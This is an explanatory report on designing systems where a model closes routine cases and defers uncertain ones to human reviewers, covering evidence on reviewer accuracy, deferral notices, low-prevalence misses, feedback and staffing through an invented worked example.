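Accuracy can differ more between reviewers than it changes for one reviewer over a shift. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. On average they caught 84% of cancers, but individuals ranged from 63% to 97%, and specificity ranged from 34% to 85%. Each radiologist saw only about 30 cancers, so much of the range in cancers caught could be luck. The range in specificity is too wide to be mostly luck, because each radiologist read mammograms from about 170 healthy women. At the invented organisation, only a reviewer at the very top of the range for cancers caught would reach the 96.8% needed to break even.

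Tailor and colleagues designed their method for reviewers who are new to the system, such as a radiologist from a neighbouring hospital covering a shift. The new reviewer first answers a small set of cases with known answers. For each new case, the rejector uses those answers and the case itself to decide whether to defer it, and one version gives more weight to the answers on similar cases. A reviewer who did well on the wrist scans in the set would then get more wrist scans.

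The method worked on photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions even when reviewers varied more. But it assumes that new reviewers come from the same population as those in the training data, and that this population doesn't change. A group of newly hired trainees would break that assumption. In Zhang and colleagues' fatigue tests, the method did slightly worse than ordinary learning to defer on the colon slides and mouse bone images.

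*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows both the reviewers on duty and their accuracy to change while the system runs. For each case, the algorithm gets a list of available reviewers, either answers or picks one of them, and gets feedback only on whether that choice was right. It chooses at random half the time at first and less often later, so that it keeps learning about options it would otherwise ignore.

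They prove that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm's total loss over T cases exceeds that of the best fixed rule by an amount that grows no faster than T^(2/3). The bound on the average excess per case therefore halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold. In one test, they used 100,000 news stories on four topics and three simulated experts, each reliable on two topics and guessing on the others. The system's accuracy rose even though the experts' topics changed during the test.

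This algorithm doesn't suit design (a) as it stands. At the rate of random choice used in the proof, the invented organisation would decide at random how to handle about 700 of its first 10,000 cases. If the options were "negative", "positive" and a single reviewer, the model would record about 230 of those as positive without anyone checking them. The algorithm also requires feedback on whether each of the model's answers was right, which nobody has for closed cases. An organisation could safely keep only part of the idea, by randomly selecting some cases that it would normally close and sending them to a reviewer.

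### Measure reviewers while they work

After launch, the organisation can add seeded cases to the queue, which have known answers but look like any others. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues note that airport security already does this as standard practice by adding simulated threats to the images of bags.

Suppose the invented organisation adds 30 seeded positives a week to its 3,000 deferred cases. This adds 1% to the reviewers' work and raises the share of positives in the queue from 3.1% to 4.1%, which might make reviewers more alert. After about three weeks, reviewers have seen roughly 100 seeded cases. If they found 90, their true catch rate is probably between 82% and 95%, so they aren't breaking even. If they found 97, it is probably between 91% and 99%, which doesn't prove that they are breaking even. With ten reviewers, it would take about eight months to get 100 results for each person,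 so the organisation can detect a problem in the team long before it can detect one in an individual.

The organisation should draw seeded positives from past deferred cases with similar scores, because obvious ones would make reviewers look more accurate than they are. Someone had to recognise each of these cases as positive, so the sample will still miss the hardest ones. Reviewers must not be able to tell which cases are seeded, and no patient or claimant should get a letter because of one. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use records of reviewers' accuracy to monitor individual workers, and recommend using the records only for deferral decisions.

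An open test is simpler to run. Clerkin, Brennan and colleagues (2023), in *Radiography advanced practitioners' clinical background*, had 22 British practitioners read 60 mammograms with known answers. The share of cancers they caught varied with how many scans they normally read per week, and reviewers would read fewer if a model closed 70% of cases. But people may read differently when they know they are in a study, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues call the laboratory effect.

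In double review, a second person decides the same case without seeing the first decision. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 deferred cases. The first finds 28 positives, the second finds 27, and 25 are the same. The first reviewer found 25 of the second's 27, which suggests a catch rate of 93%. This estimate works only if their mistakes are independent. If both miss the same tenth of the positives and find all the others, they will appear to catch 100% when the true rate is 90%.

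In British breast screening, two specialists read each woman's mammograms. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for the English trial, points out that both normally read a batch in the same order, so their attention could lapse on the same women. Reversing the order for one of them made no difference in the trial's short sessions, but shuffling a queue takes so little effort that it may still be worth doing.

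Delayed outcomes can reveal positives that both reviewers missed. In the English data, screening detected cancer in 8,761 women, and another 2,046 developed symptoms and were diagnosed with cancer within three years. On those figures, screening caught 81% of the cancers, though some of the others probably grew after the scan. An insurer might learn of missed fraud sooner, from an investigation or a repeat claim.

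By the time an organisation has three years of outcomes, the model, the threshold and half the reviewers may have changed. The old figures are still useful for correcting the faster measures. If seeded cases gave a catch rate of 95% for a past period and outcomes later showed it was 88%, the organisation should assume that its current seeded results are also several points too high, and set the threshold using the corrected figure.

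## Decide what reviewers are told about a deferred case

Two experiments suggest that a note such as "the model deferred" changes people's decisions, improving them in one experiment and worsening them in the other.

For each deferred case, an organisation can tell reviewers nothing about the model, tell them that it deferred, show them its uncertain prediction, or give them its reasons. Reviewers may work out that the model deferred even if they are told nothing. At the invented organisation, they know that the model didn't close any of the files in their queue, whatever the screen shows, unless the organisation mixes in other files. In design (b), they can also infer something from an empty space where other cases have a prediction.

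### Four messages about wildlife photographs

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, compared telling reviewers nothing, telling them that the model had deferred, showing them its prediction, and giving them both the deferral notice and the prediction. Reviewers decided whether an animal was present in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten of the photographs contain no animal, because wind or heat also triggers the cameras. When an animal is present, it may be camouflaged, far away or partly out of the frame.

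The system follows design (a). A group of models scores each photograph, and a rule defers those whose scores fall in one band. The researchers chose the band by looking for the best combined accuracy on photographs that volunteers had already labelled, with a limit on how many the system could defer. They settled on about 1%. The models were right on 97.8% of the photographs they kept and 57.7% of those they deferred.

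The researchers then recruited 198 people online, who each judged 80 deferred photographs, 20 with each kind of message. They picked the photographs so that the models were right on exactly half.

| Message | Photographs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
| "AI model predicts no animal present" (or the opposite) | about 56% |
| Both of the above | about 59% |

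The last two figures follow from averages in the paper. Telling reviewers that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points compared with not telling them, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Showing them the model's prediction lowered their accuracy by 2.4 points on average, with or without the deferral notice.

The harm came from the photographs the models got wrong. Participants who saw only the prediction judged 41.9% of these correctly, compared with 50.6% under the other messages. Compared with no message, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while a correct one raised it by only 5.1. Bondi and colleagues attribute the difference to people and models tending to find the same photographs hard. Without any message, participants already agreed with the models on 69.6% of the photographs the models got right, so few people were left for a correct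 prediction to sway. They agreed on only 44.9% of those the models got wrong, so a wrong prediction could mislead more people.

If those gains and losses stayed the same, showing the prediction would start to help once the model was right on about 63% of deferred cases. At the invented organisation, predicting "negative" for every deferred case would be right almost 97% of the time. That accuracy doesn't settle whether to show the prediction, because all the errors would fall on the 93 positives, which the queue is meant to find.

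It is less clear why the deferral notice helped. Bondi and colleagues think that participants took it as a sign of a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but they didn't measure time spent. It is also possible that participants were less careful when they saw no notice. They knew that the model sometimes deferred, but not that it had deferred on all 80 photographs, so they may have assumed that a photograph without a notice was easy. If every case in a queue has the same notice, reviewers can't make that comparison, and the benefit may disappear.

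The practice round may also have exaggerated the harm from predictions, because the model was right on nine of the ten practice examples but only half of the real ones. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other data, other uses of a model or people with more expertise. They gave the same survey to two experts who work with the Serengeti photographs. Both did better when they knew the model had deferred, but the messages otherwise affected them somewhat differently.

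### When "the model defers to you" sounds like "nothing there"

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested a similar notice on 259 clinicians in nine US states and got a worse result. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Each clinician read nine online case descriptions based on real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. Each cause has its own standard treatment and a patient can have more than one, so every case included a separate question about each.

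Clinicians assessed the first three vignettes without the model. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see the model's score for all three causes. The remaining 134 saw the same scores, except that "the model defers to you" replaced any score the system withheld. Three of those six vignettes had at least one withheld score.

The clinicians made every treatment decision themselves, so this is design (b). It applies to design (a) only by analogy, because no model closed any cases.

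The results below cover only the 28 predictions, out of 135, that the system was set to withhold. About nine in ten of these were wrong.

| | No model | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed a treatment and didn't get it (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got a treatment they didn't need (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
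| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnostic false negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnostic false positives | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Bad predictions led clinicians to give more unnecessary treatment and to leave more patients who needed treatment without it. Withholding those predictions returned unnecessary treatment to its original level, but clinicians still failed to treat about as many patients who needed it as when they saw the bad predictions. Jabbour and colleagues point out that for this illness, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

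The researchers suggest that clinicians probably read "the model defers to you" as "the model found nothing". To prevent this, the researchers had required clinicians in that group to tick a statement that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before continuing. The diagnostic figures still fit the explanation, since false positives were lower and false negatives higher than without a model, as expected if people lean towards "no".

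Another explanation is that the scores still on the screen drew attention away from the conditions whose scores were withheld. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure may treat that and think less about pneumonia. The study can't separate the two explanations. It also can't show how much of the effect came from the wording of the notice, because no group had predictions withheld without one.

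The evidence for undertreatment is also weaker than the table suggests. The rise in treatment false negatives from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the study's registered main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which recovered almost completely. The rise in diagnostic false negatives was not significant. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, even though the vignettes without a model always came first, because clinicians did better in the later vignettes on the causes that the model had judged correctly.

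The notice's effect may depend on clinicians' experience with decision-support tools. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in their practice, treatment false negatives were 13 points higher with the notice than without a model, compared with 2 points higher among the 78 who had. Jabbour and colleagues call this comparison exploratory and did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians, and any of these factors could explain the difference.

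The study has two more limits. Clinicians answering an online survey, with no real patient, may take less care or rely on a model differently. The researchers also decided which predictions to withhold by checking them against the known diagnoses, which a working system wouldn't have. It would show some confident errors and withhold more correct predictions. The study therefore measures how people react to a notice, and a real system could easily do worse overall.

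The two experiments may disagree because Bondi's participants answered one question per photograph, while Jabbour's clinicians saw scores for some conditions and had to judge the others themselves. The baselines also differed. The wildlife participants knew about the model even when they saw no message, whereas the clinicians did their first three vignettes before hearing of it.

Design (a) can produce screens like Jabbour's. Suppose the invented organisation reads scans, and its model decides whether there is a fracture but defers on whether there is a tumour. The reviewer then opens a file that already contains the model's answer about the fracture. If the share of positives that reviewers miss rose by the same 11 points, they would miss about ten more of the 93 positives each week, more than the seven the model closes. There is no reason to expect exactly that figure, but an effect a third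 as large would still be worth avoiding.

### Choosing together what to close and what to show

In both experiments, the researchers fixed the deferral rule and varied only the message. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) choose the rule and the message together. Their method is based on a single curve, V(x), the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after learning that the model's probability of "true" is x.

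If the model decides alone, it is right with probability x when it answers "true" and 1 − x when it answers "false". The designer therefore compares V(x) with the larger of x and 1 − x. If V(x) is lower, the model should decide the case, and otherwise a person should.

The shape of the curve determines what to show that person. If V is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, people do at least as well with each exact score as with an average over several cases. In the fact-checking experiment described below, the estimated curve predicted that people would be right 67.3% of the time if they knew only that 65% of all statements were true, and 73.2% of the time if the statements were sorted into three groups and they saw the average score for each. If part of the curve bends downwards, which could happen if confident scores make people stop trying, people do better when some of the detail is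 hidden.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability that a message conveys, but Jabbour and colleagues suspect that wording also has an effect. To avoid effects of wording, Agarwal and colleagues expressed every message as a probability, so their results can't help in choosing between phrases.

The curve comes from an experiment in which 1,501 people each judged 30 statements as true or false, with help from a calibrated score based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. People beat the model when its score was between 0.33 and 0.69. Outside that range, they would have done better by copying the model. At a score of 0.5, where the model could only guess, people were right 62% of the time. In a second experiment, another 2,000 people judged 40 statements each under five arrangements.

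| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No score | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | Exact score | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three average scores | 72.5% |
| Model settles confident cases, people decide the rest | No individual score | 74.7% |
| Model settles confident cases, people decide the rest | Exact score | 74.9% |

The model alone would have been right on 73.3% of statements. Once it had settled its confident cases, showing people its scores on the others raised accuracy by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Without those scores, people were told only that 57% of the statements passed to them were true. The researchers calculated accuracy on the cases the model settled from its calibrated scores, since nobody judged those statements.

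People did worse than they would have by copying the model, mainly because they were too sure of their own judgement. The researchers estimated that removing this overconfidence would have added 1.7 points to accuracy, while removing distrust of the model would have added 0.1. Professionals may respond to a model differently. In an experiment with radiologists, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that showing the model's predictions did not improve performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. An organisation can't tell from results with online fact-checkers how its own reviewers will use a score.

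The result is also a poor guide to whether the invented organisation should show scores, because most of its deferred cases have much lower scores. In the fact-checking experiment, people received statements with scores between about 0.33 and 0.69, so the score told them little. The invented organisation defers anything above 0.5%, since a missed positive costs much more than a review. Most scores in its queue are therefore only a few per cent, and a reviewer could reasonably take a score of 2% to mean "almost certainly negative". People in the experiment spent about 40% less time on statements with a score of 1 than on those with a score of 0.5. If low scores have the same effect, reviewers would hurry through the cases the organisation is paying them to check.

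If the goal were to maximise accuracy, the model would close nearly all of those cases anyway. Agarwal and colleagues allow other goals, so the organisation could estimate how often reviewers miss positives at each displayed score and include the harm of a miss in the calculation. The estimates would require many known positives with low scores, which are the hardest to collect. Until the organisation has them, it should hide the scores from reviewers.

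Better models also change how much people can add. In a 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's scores with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, which was right on 86.4% of statements when it could search the web. Under the best arrangement, the share of statements decided by people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the accuracy they add over the model alone would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people saw the model's score and decided every statement, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than the model's alone. These estimates come from the 2024 curve, with no new participants. The original participants also saw the correct answer after every statement, which reviewers of deferred cases seldom do.

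### Giving the model's reasons

None of these experiments tested giving reviewers reasons. Agarwal and colleagues cite studies in which explanations had little overall effect on people's accuracy, and say there is little work on what form explanations should take.

An organisation could explain either the model's prediction or the decision to defer. Explaining the prediction, as in "There is a bright area in the left lung", reveals it, so it could mislead reviewers in the same way as the predictions in the wildlife experiment. Explaining the deferral, as in "The model has seen few scans from this scanner", tells reviewers why the case needs a careful look without hinting at the answer. This is easy when a simple rule defers the case, such as a rule for new scanners or new types of claim. When the score causes the deferral, the only honest explanation is that the score was too high to close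 the case, which has the same problem as showing scores.

The organisation could show reasons after the reviewer has recorded a decision, and let the reviewer reconsider. The reasons then couldn't influence the first judgement, but the gain might be small. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that fact-checking would be 75.3% accurate if software combined people's own assessments with the model's score in the best possible way, compared with 74.9% when the model decided its confident cases and people decided the rest.

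### Wording the notice

A sensible first draft of the message for the invented organisation is "The model could not rule out a positive. Nobody else will check this case." Both sentences are true of every case in an ordinary queue with one reviewer per case. The first avoids the word "defers", which some clinicians seem to have taken as an all-clear. The second tells reviewers that no one will catch a mistake they make.

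This wording might instead make reviewers flag too many cases. If they wrongly flagged 8% of negatives rather than 5%, false alarms would rise from 145 to about 233 a week. That is still fewer than the 495 they raised when they read everything.

If a file contains several questions, the notice should appear beside each open one, and the reviewer should have to answer each of these before the model's findings on the other questions appear. This hides the neighbouring scores that may have distracted Jabbour's clinicians. Explaining the notice during training is worthwhile but probably not enough, since those clinicians had all ticked its correct meaning a few minutes earlier.

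The organisation can compare two wordings of the notice by giving each to a random half of its reviewers and counting the seeded positives each group catches. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%, it needs about 200 seeded positives for each wording. With 30 seeded positives a week split between the two groups, that takes about 13 weeks. A difference in false alarms would show up much sooner, because nearly all deferred cases are negative. Any later change to the notice needs the same test, because the old catch rate was measured with different wording.

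## Prepare for reviewers who see only difficult cases

Each clinician in Jabbour's study read nine cases, and each participant in the wildlife experiment judged 80 photographs. With ten reviewers, the invented organisation would send each of them 300 deferred cases a week, month after month. To guess how that would affect them, it has to combine evidence from short experiments, screening records and studies of doctors who used AI in other ways. The evidence is strongest on how people's decisions change with the share of positive cases they see.

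### Why people miss rare things

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to it in 2005 with visual search experiments, in which people look for a target among other items. In a simulated baggage check cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

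Signal detection theory separates two possible causes of missed positives. Discrimination is how well a person can tell positives from negatives, and the criterion is how suspicious a case must look before the person calls it positive. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence of 1–30% and one near 50%. When positives were rare, people's criterion became much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their discrimination barely changed. They therefore missed more positives and usually raised fewer false alarms. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the true average may be lower. Professionals showed about the same shift as novices.

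People also stop looking sooner as targets become rarer. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they then look directly at fewer of the objects in each image.

The effect also appears in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of cancers in daily work than in that session.

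### What a richer queue should do

Triage should work against this effect. Reviewers who used to meet one positive in 100 cases now meet about three, so they should miss fewer and raise more false alarms. The theory gives a rough size for the change. If reviewers adjusted perfectly to the new mix, their criterion would loosen by

ln(old odds / new odds) / d′

The odds of negatives to positives fall from 99:1 to about 31:1. Reviewers who catch 90% of positives and wrongly flag 5% of negatives have a d′, a measure of discrimination, of 2.93. This means that positives look more suspicious to them than negatives by an average of 2.93 standard deviations. Their criterion would therefore loosen by 0.39 standard deviations.

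| How far the criterion loosens | Positives caught | Negatives flagged | Positives found a week | False alarms a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 90.0% | 5.0% | 83.7 | 145 |
| Half the predicted amount | 93.0% | 7.4% | 86.5 | 215 |
| The predicted amount | 95.3% | 10.5% | 88.6 | 307 |
| Enough to find 90 positives again | 96.8% | 14.1% | 90.0 | 408 |

Perfect adjustment would recover about five of the six positives that the organisation loses each week by closing cases. But the calculation assumes that reviewers can tell positives from negatives as well in the queue as they did in the whole stream, which is unlikely because the cases in the queue are harder.

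Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three radiologists read mammograms of 758 women from ordinary Swedish screening, half of whom had a cancer diagnosis within two years. The radiologists, who didn't know how many of the women had cancer, caught 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. The radiologists who first read the same mammograms during screening had caught 61% and cleared 98%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and, without realising it, lowered their threshold for flagging a mammogram.

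The result moved in the predicted direction, but a looser criterion explains only part of it. By the same arithmetic, loosening the criterion enough to raise the catch rate from 61% to 81% should have lowered the share of healthy women cleared only from 98% to about 94%. The study radiologists must also have been worse at telling women with cancer from healthy women. They had no earlier mammograms or biopsy history to consult, and no patient depended on their answers. Half of their cases were cancers, compared with 3.1% positives in the invented queue.

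### When nobody tells reviewers the answer

The prediction also depends on feedback. In the meta-analysis, the criterion shifted further when experimenters told people after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that no target was present, and Caruso and colleagues think this strengthens the habit of reporting no target. Some experiments without feedback found the reverse, with people putting more borderline items into a category as it became rarer. This pattern is called prevalence-induced concept change. In studies of blood cells and road hazards, withholding feedback removed the low-prevalence effect without reversing it.

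Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested people on cases that a learning-to-defer rule had passed to them. Each of 226 people recruited online sorted 150 photographs of galaxies into smooth and not smooth, without feedback. Some saw an even mix, and others saw nine of one kind for every one of the other. People who saw mostly smooth galaxies judged 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% for people who saw an even mix and 79% for those who saw few smooth ones. People did worse on whichever kind was common, which is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect.

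Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants behaved like students taking a multiple-choice test, who start to doubt themselves when the answer has been "B" six times in a row. After long runs of one answer, people who saw an uneven mix of cases were more often wrong when they switched to another answer. This analysis was exploratory, and one session with amateurs is weak evidence about professionals.

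If the invented organisation's reviewers behaved like this, they would already have been flagging too many negatives when only 1% of cases were positive. At 3.1%, they might flag slightly fewer and miss slightly more positives, which would reverse the gain in the table. Reviewers of deferred cases seldom learn the correct answer soon after they decide, so the experiments without feedback are closer to their situation. The organisation should plan on a catch rate no better than the old 90% until tests with seeded cases show otherwise.

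### What easy cases do for people

Easy cases are quick, and they remind reviewers what a normal case looks like. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in German breast screening, who still read every examination, spent a median of 16 seconds on those AI had tagged as normal, 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified, and 99 seconds on those its safety net had picked out. The normal tag itself may have made them read faster. Still, a model that closed the examinations tagged as normal, 57% of the total, would remove most of the quick ones. Reviewers may tire more without them, but this is an inference, since the English screening data came from a mix of mostly easy cases.

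Reviewers at the invented organisation would still see 2,907 negatives a week, but only ones that looked odd enough for the model to score them above the threshold. After a year, a reviewer's idea of a normal scan might be based largely on normal scans that look abnormal. Trainees are at greater risk because they may never have learned what a normal scan looks like. *Deskilling dilemma* argues that doctors who see fewer common cases early in training fail to develop pattern recognition, but it offers no data of its own.

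The evidence people usually cite for lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor looks. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before and 22.4% after. Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the drop and attributed part of it to overreliance on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the study did not randomise the 1,443 procedures, so a change in patients or the season could also explain the drop.

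*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a larger trial in Norway, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after, but the difference between before and after disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor had done each procedure. The result for the experienced group is compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, so the two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest.

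Neither study is direct evidence about deferral. A doctor doing a colonoscopy with AI sees every patient and relies on the software to do some of the looking. A reviewer of deferred cases does all the looking, on fewer and harder cases, and may well get better at those. The comparison is more relevant to what happens if the model fails, because the reviewers would then have to read all 10,000 cases a week again, including 7,000 of a kind they hadn't seen for months.

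### Whether the job gets better or worse

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people did better work and liked it more when a model chose their cases. They asked 196 people to name the object in 20 deliberately blurred photographs. People given photographs that the model had deferred got 84.5% right if they knew about the deferral and 83.7% if they didn't, while people given randomly chosen photographs got 67.1%. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.65 for those who knew about the deferral, 3.62 for those who didn't, and 3.35 for those with random photographs. People with deferred photographs also felt more confident in their own ability, which accounted for their higher satisfaction.

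The model had learned where people were likely to be right and deferred accordingly. The deferred photographs were fairly easy for people but hard for the model, which would have got only 60% of them right. If an organisation instead defers whatever its model is unsure of, its reviewers may get the cases that everyone finds hard. The experiment also took about ten minutes, which is too short to show boredom, strain or pride in difficult work.

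People do care about workers' enjoyment when they hand out work. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) had 800 people play a manager who gives projects to an AI or a human worker. When nobody mentioned the stakes, participants would accept one point less accuracy for about 3.5 extra points of the worker's enjoyment on a 100-point scale. When the stakes were high, they wanted about six. They also gave more weight to sparing a worker something unpleasant than to offering something pleasant. An organisation that gives reviewers easier work to keep them from leaving also trades accuracy for enjoyment, and if it reads scans, patients get less accurate results.

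### What reviewers conclude from being sent a case

After a month, the invented organisation's reviewers would have seen about 12,000 deferred cases, 97% of them negative. They could reasonably learn to expect a deferred case to be negative. If the system deferred far fewer cases, most of them positive, they could learn to expect a positive. Both are guesses about reviewers of deferred cases, but people who repeatedly check a machine's work do seem to change.

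*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. The code may have improved in the meantime, and the study did not use a deferral rule to select what people reviewed. The median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could mean that reviewers took more care or just that the code waited longer for review.

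A change like this does more damage if developers retrain the model on reviewers' decisions. Flagged cases usually get a biopsy or an investigation, which corrects most false alarms. Nobody follows up a positive case that a reviewer cleared by mistake, so the records end up with too few positives.

Suppose 10,000 cases each have a true risk of 0.55%, just above the organisation's threshold of 0.5%, so 55 are positive. If reviewers catch 90% of these, only 49.5, or 0.495% of the cases, are recorded as positive. A model trained on these records would score the cases below 0.5% and close them all. If reviewers cleared cases more readily and caught only 80%, the retrained model would close every case with a true risk below 0.625%. If developers then label closed cases as negatives in the next round of training, the scores of similar cases still in the queue will fall too. Coverage would rise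 although nobody had shown that the extra cases were safe to close.

Training on reviewers' raw flags, with no follow-up, would instead make the model defer more. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of negatives, cases with a 0.5% risk would appear to have a 5.4% risk. Developers can avoid both problems by taking the correct answers from a source other than the reviewer, as learning to defer already requires. Before replacing a model, they should also run the old and new versions on the same labelled cases and find out why any case has moved from deferred to closed.

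### Remedies

Mixing routine cases back into the queue, the obvious remedy, lowers prevalence because nearly all of them are negative. Suppose the organisation adds 1,000 randomly chosen closed cases a week, one of which is positive. The queue now holds 94 positives in 4,000 cases, or 2.4%. If reviewers adjust as the theory predicts, their catch rate falls from 95.3% to 94.3%, and they still find 88.6 positives a week. The extra positive they may find among the added cases offsets the ones they now miss in the rest. False alarms rise from 307 to about 347.

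By this calculation, 1,000 extra reviews find no additional positives. They can still be worth doing because they keep reviewers familiar with normal cases and provide an audit sample of the cases the model closes.

There is better evidence that adding positive cases improves detection. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only inserting short bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done worked, and that this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting seeded cases did not improve detection over having two people screen.

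Airports seed X-rays of bags with images of weapons. Screeners learn at once when they have spotted one, and must retrain if their monthly results fall too low, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. The images aren't always convincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners described threats placed where they would be so easy to find that no terrorist would put them there. Reviewers who can recognise seeded cases learn to watch for seeded cases, which doesn't help them catch real ones.

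Confirming each correct negative could make reviewers less willing to call anything positive. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which summaries that exaggerated participants' misses made them flag far too many cases. An organisation shouldn't exaggerate misses, but it can tell reviewers promptly about each seeded positive they miss and leave the correct negatives for a monthly summary. The evidence on summaries is thin because all the estimates in the meta-analysis came from one publication. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports a type of feedback that didn't help.

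Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix of deferred cases may be uneven. This might stop them from doubting a long run of negatives, but it could also encourage them to expect no positives. Since misses are the more harmful error here, the notice should give the weekly number of positives along with the percentage. "About 90 of this week's cases are positive" is as accurate as "97% are negative" and less likely to make reviewers complacent.

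If the main worry is that the model might fail, rotation would protect skills better than scattered routine cases, though this is an inference. With ten reviewers, a different reviewer each week could take 300 cases from the unsorted stream while the others handle the queue. Everyone would get a turn every ten weeks, and the total would rise by 210 reviews a week, or 7%. In the experiments with bursts, a looser criterion persisted after the burst ended, so a week at 1% prevalence might leave a reviewer stricter when she returned to the queue. The organisation could check for this by comparing her catch rate on seeded cases in the weeks before and after.

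Training probably won't remove the prevalence effect, since professionals showed it as much as novices. It may do more for new staff. Before they start on the queue, they could read several hundred old cases with known answers, of the kind the model now closes.

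## Work out how many reviewers the deferred cases need

The invented organisation's model closes 70% of cases but saves less than 70% of the reviewers' time, because it closes the quick ones. Suppose the 10,000 cases took 2 minutes each on average, or 333 hours a week. If the 3,000 deferred cases take 4 minutes each, they need 200 hours, so the model saves 40% of the time. The 7,000 closed cases must then have taken about 1.1 minutes each.

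The German screening figures show a similar gap between the share of examinations skipped and the share of reading time saved, although radiologists there still read every examination. If they skipped the 57% that AI tagged as normal, they would save roughly 41% of their reading time, based on the median times for normal and unclassified examinations.

If a notice that nobody else will check their work leads reviewers to spend 5 minutes on each case, the saving falls to 25%. At 6 minutes 40 seconds, it disappears. Adding the 1,000 routine cases and 30 seeded positives proposed earlier would take about 21 hours a week and reduce the original 40% saving to 34%.

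### Why reviewers need spare time

Cases arrive unevenly, so a queue forms even when reviewers have enough hours in total. The simplest formula for the average wait covers one reviewer, cases that arrive at random and review times that vary widely:

Average wait = u / (1 − u) × average review time

Here u is utilisation, the share of the reviewer's time that cases take up.

| Utilisation | Wait, in review times | Wait, at 4 minutes a case |
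|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 16 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 36 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 76 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 6.6 hours |

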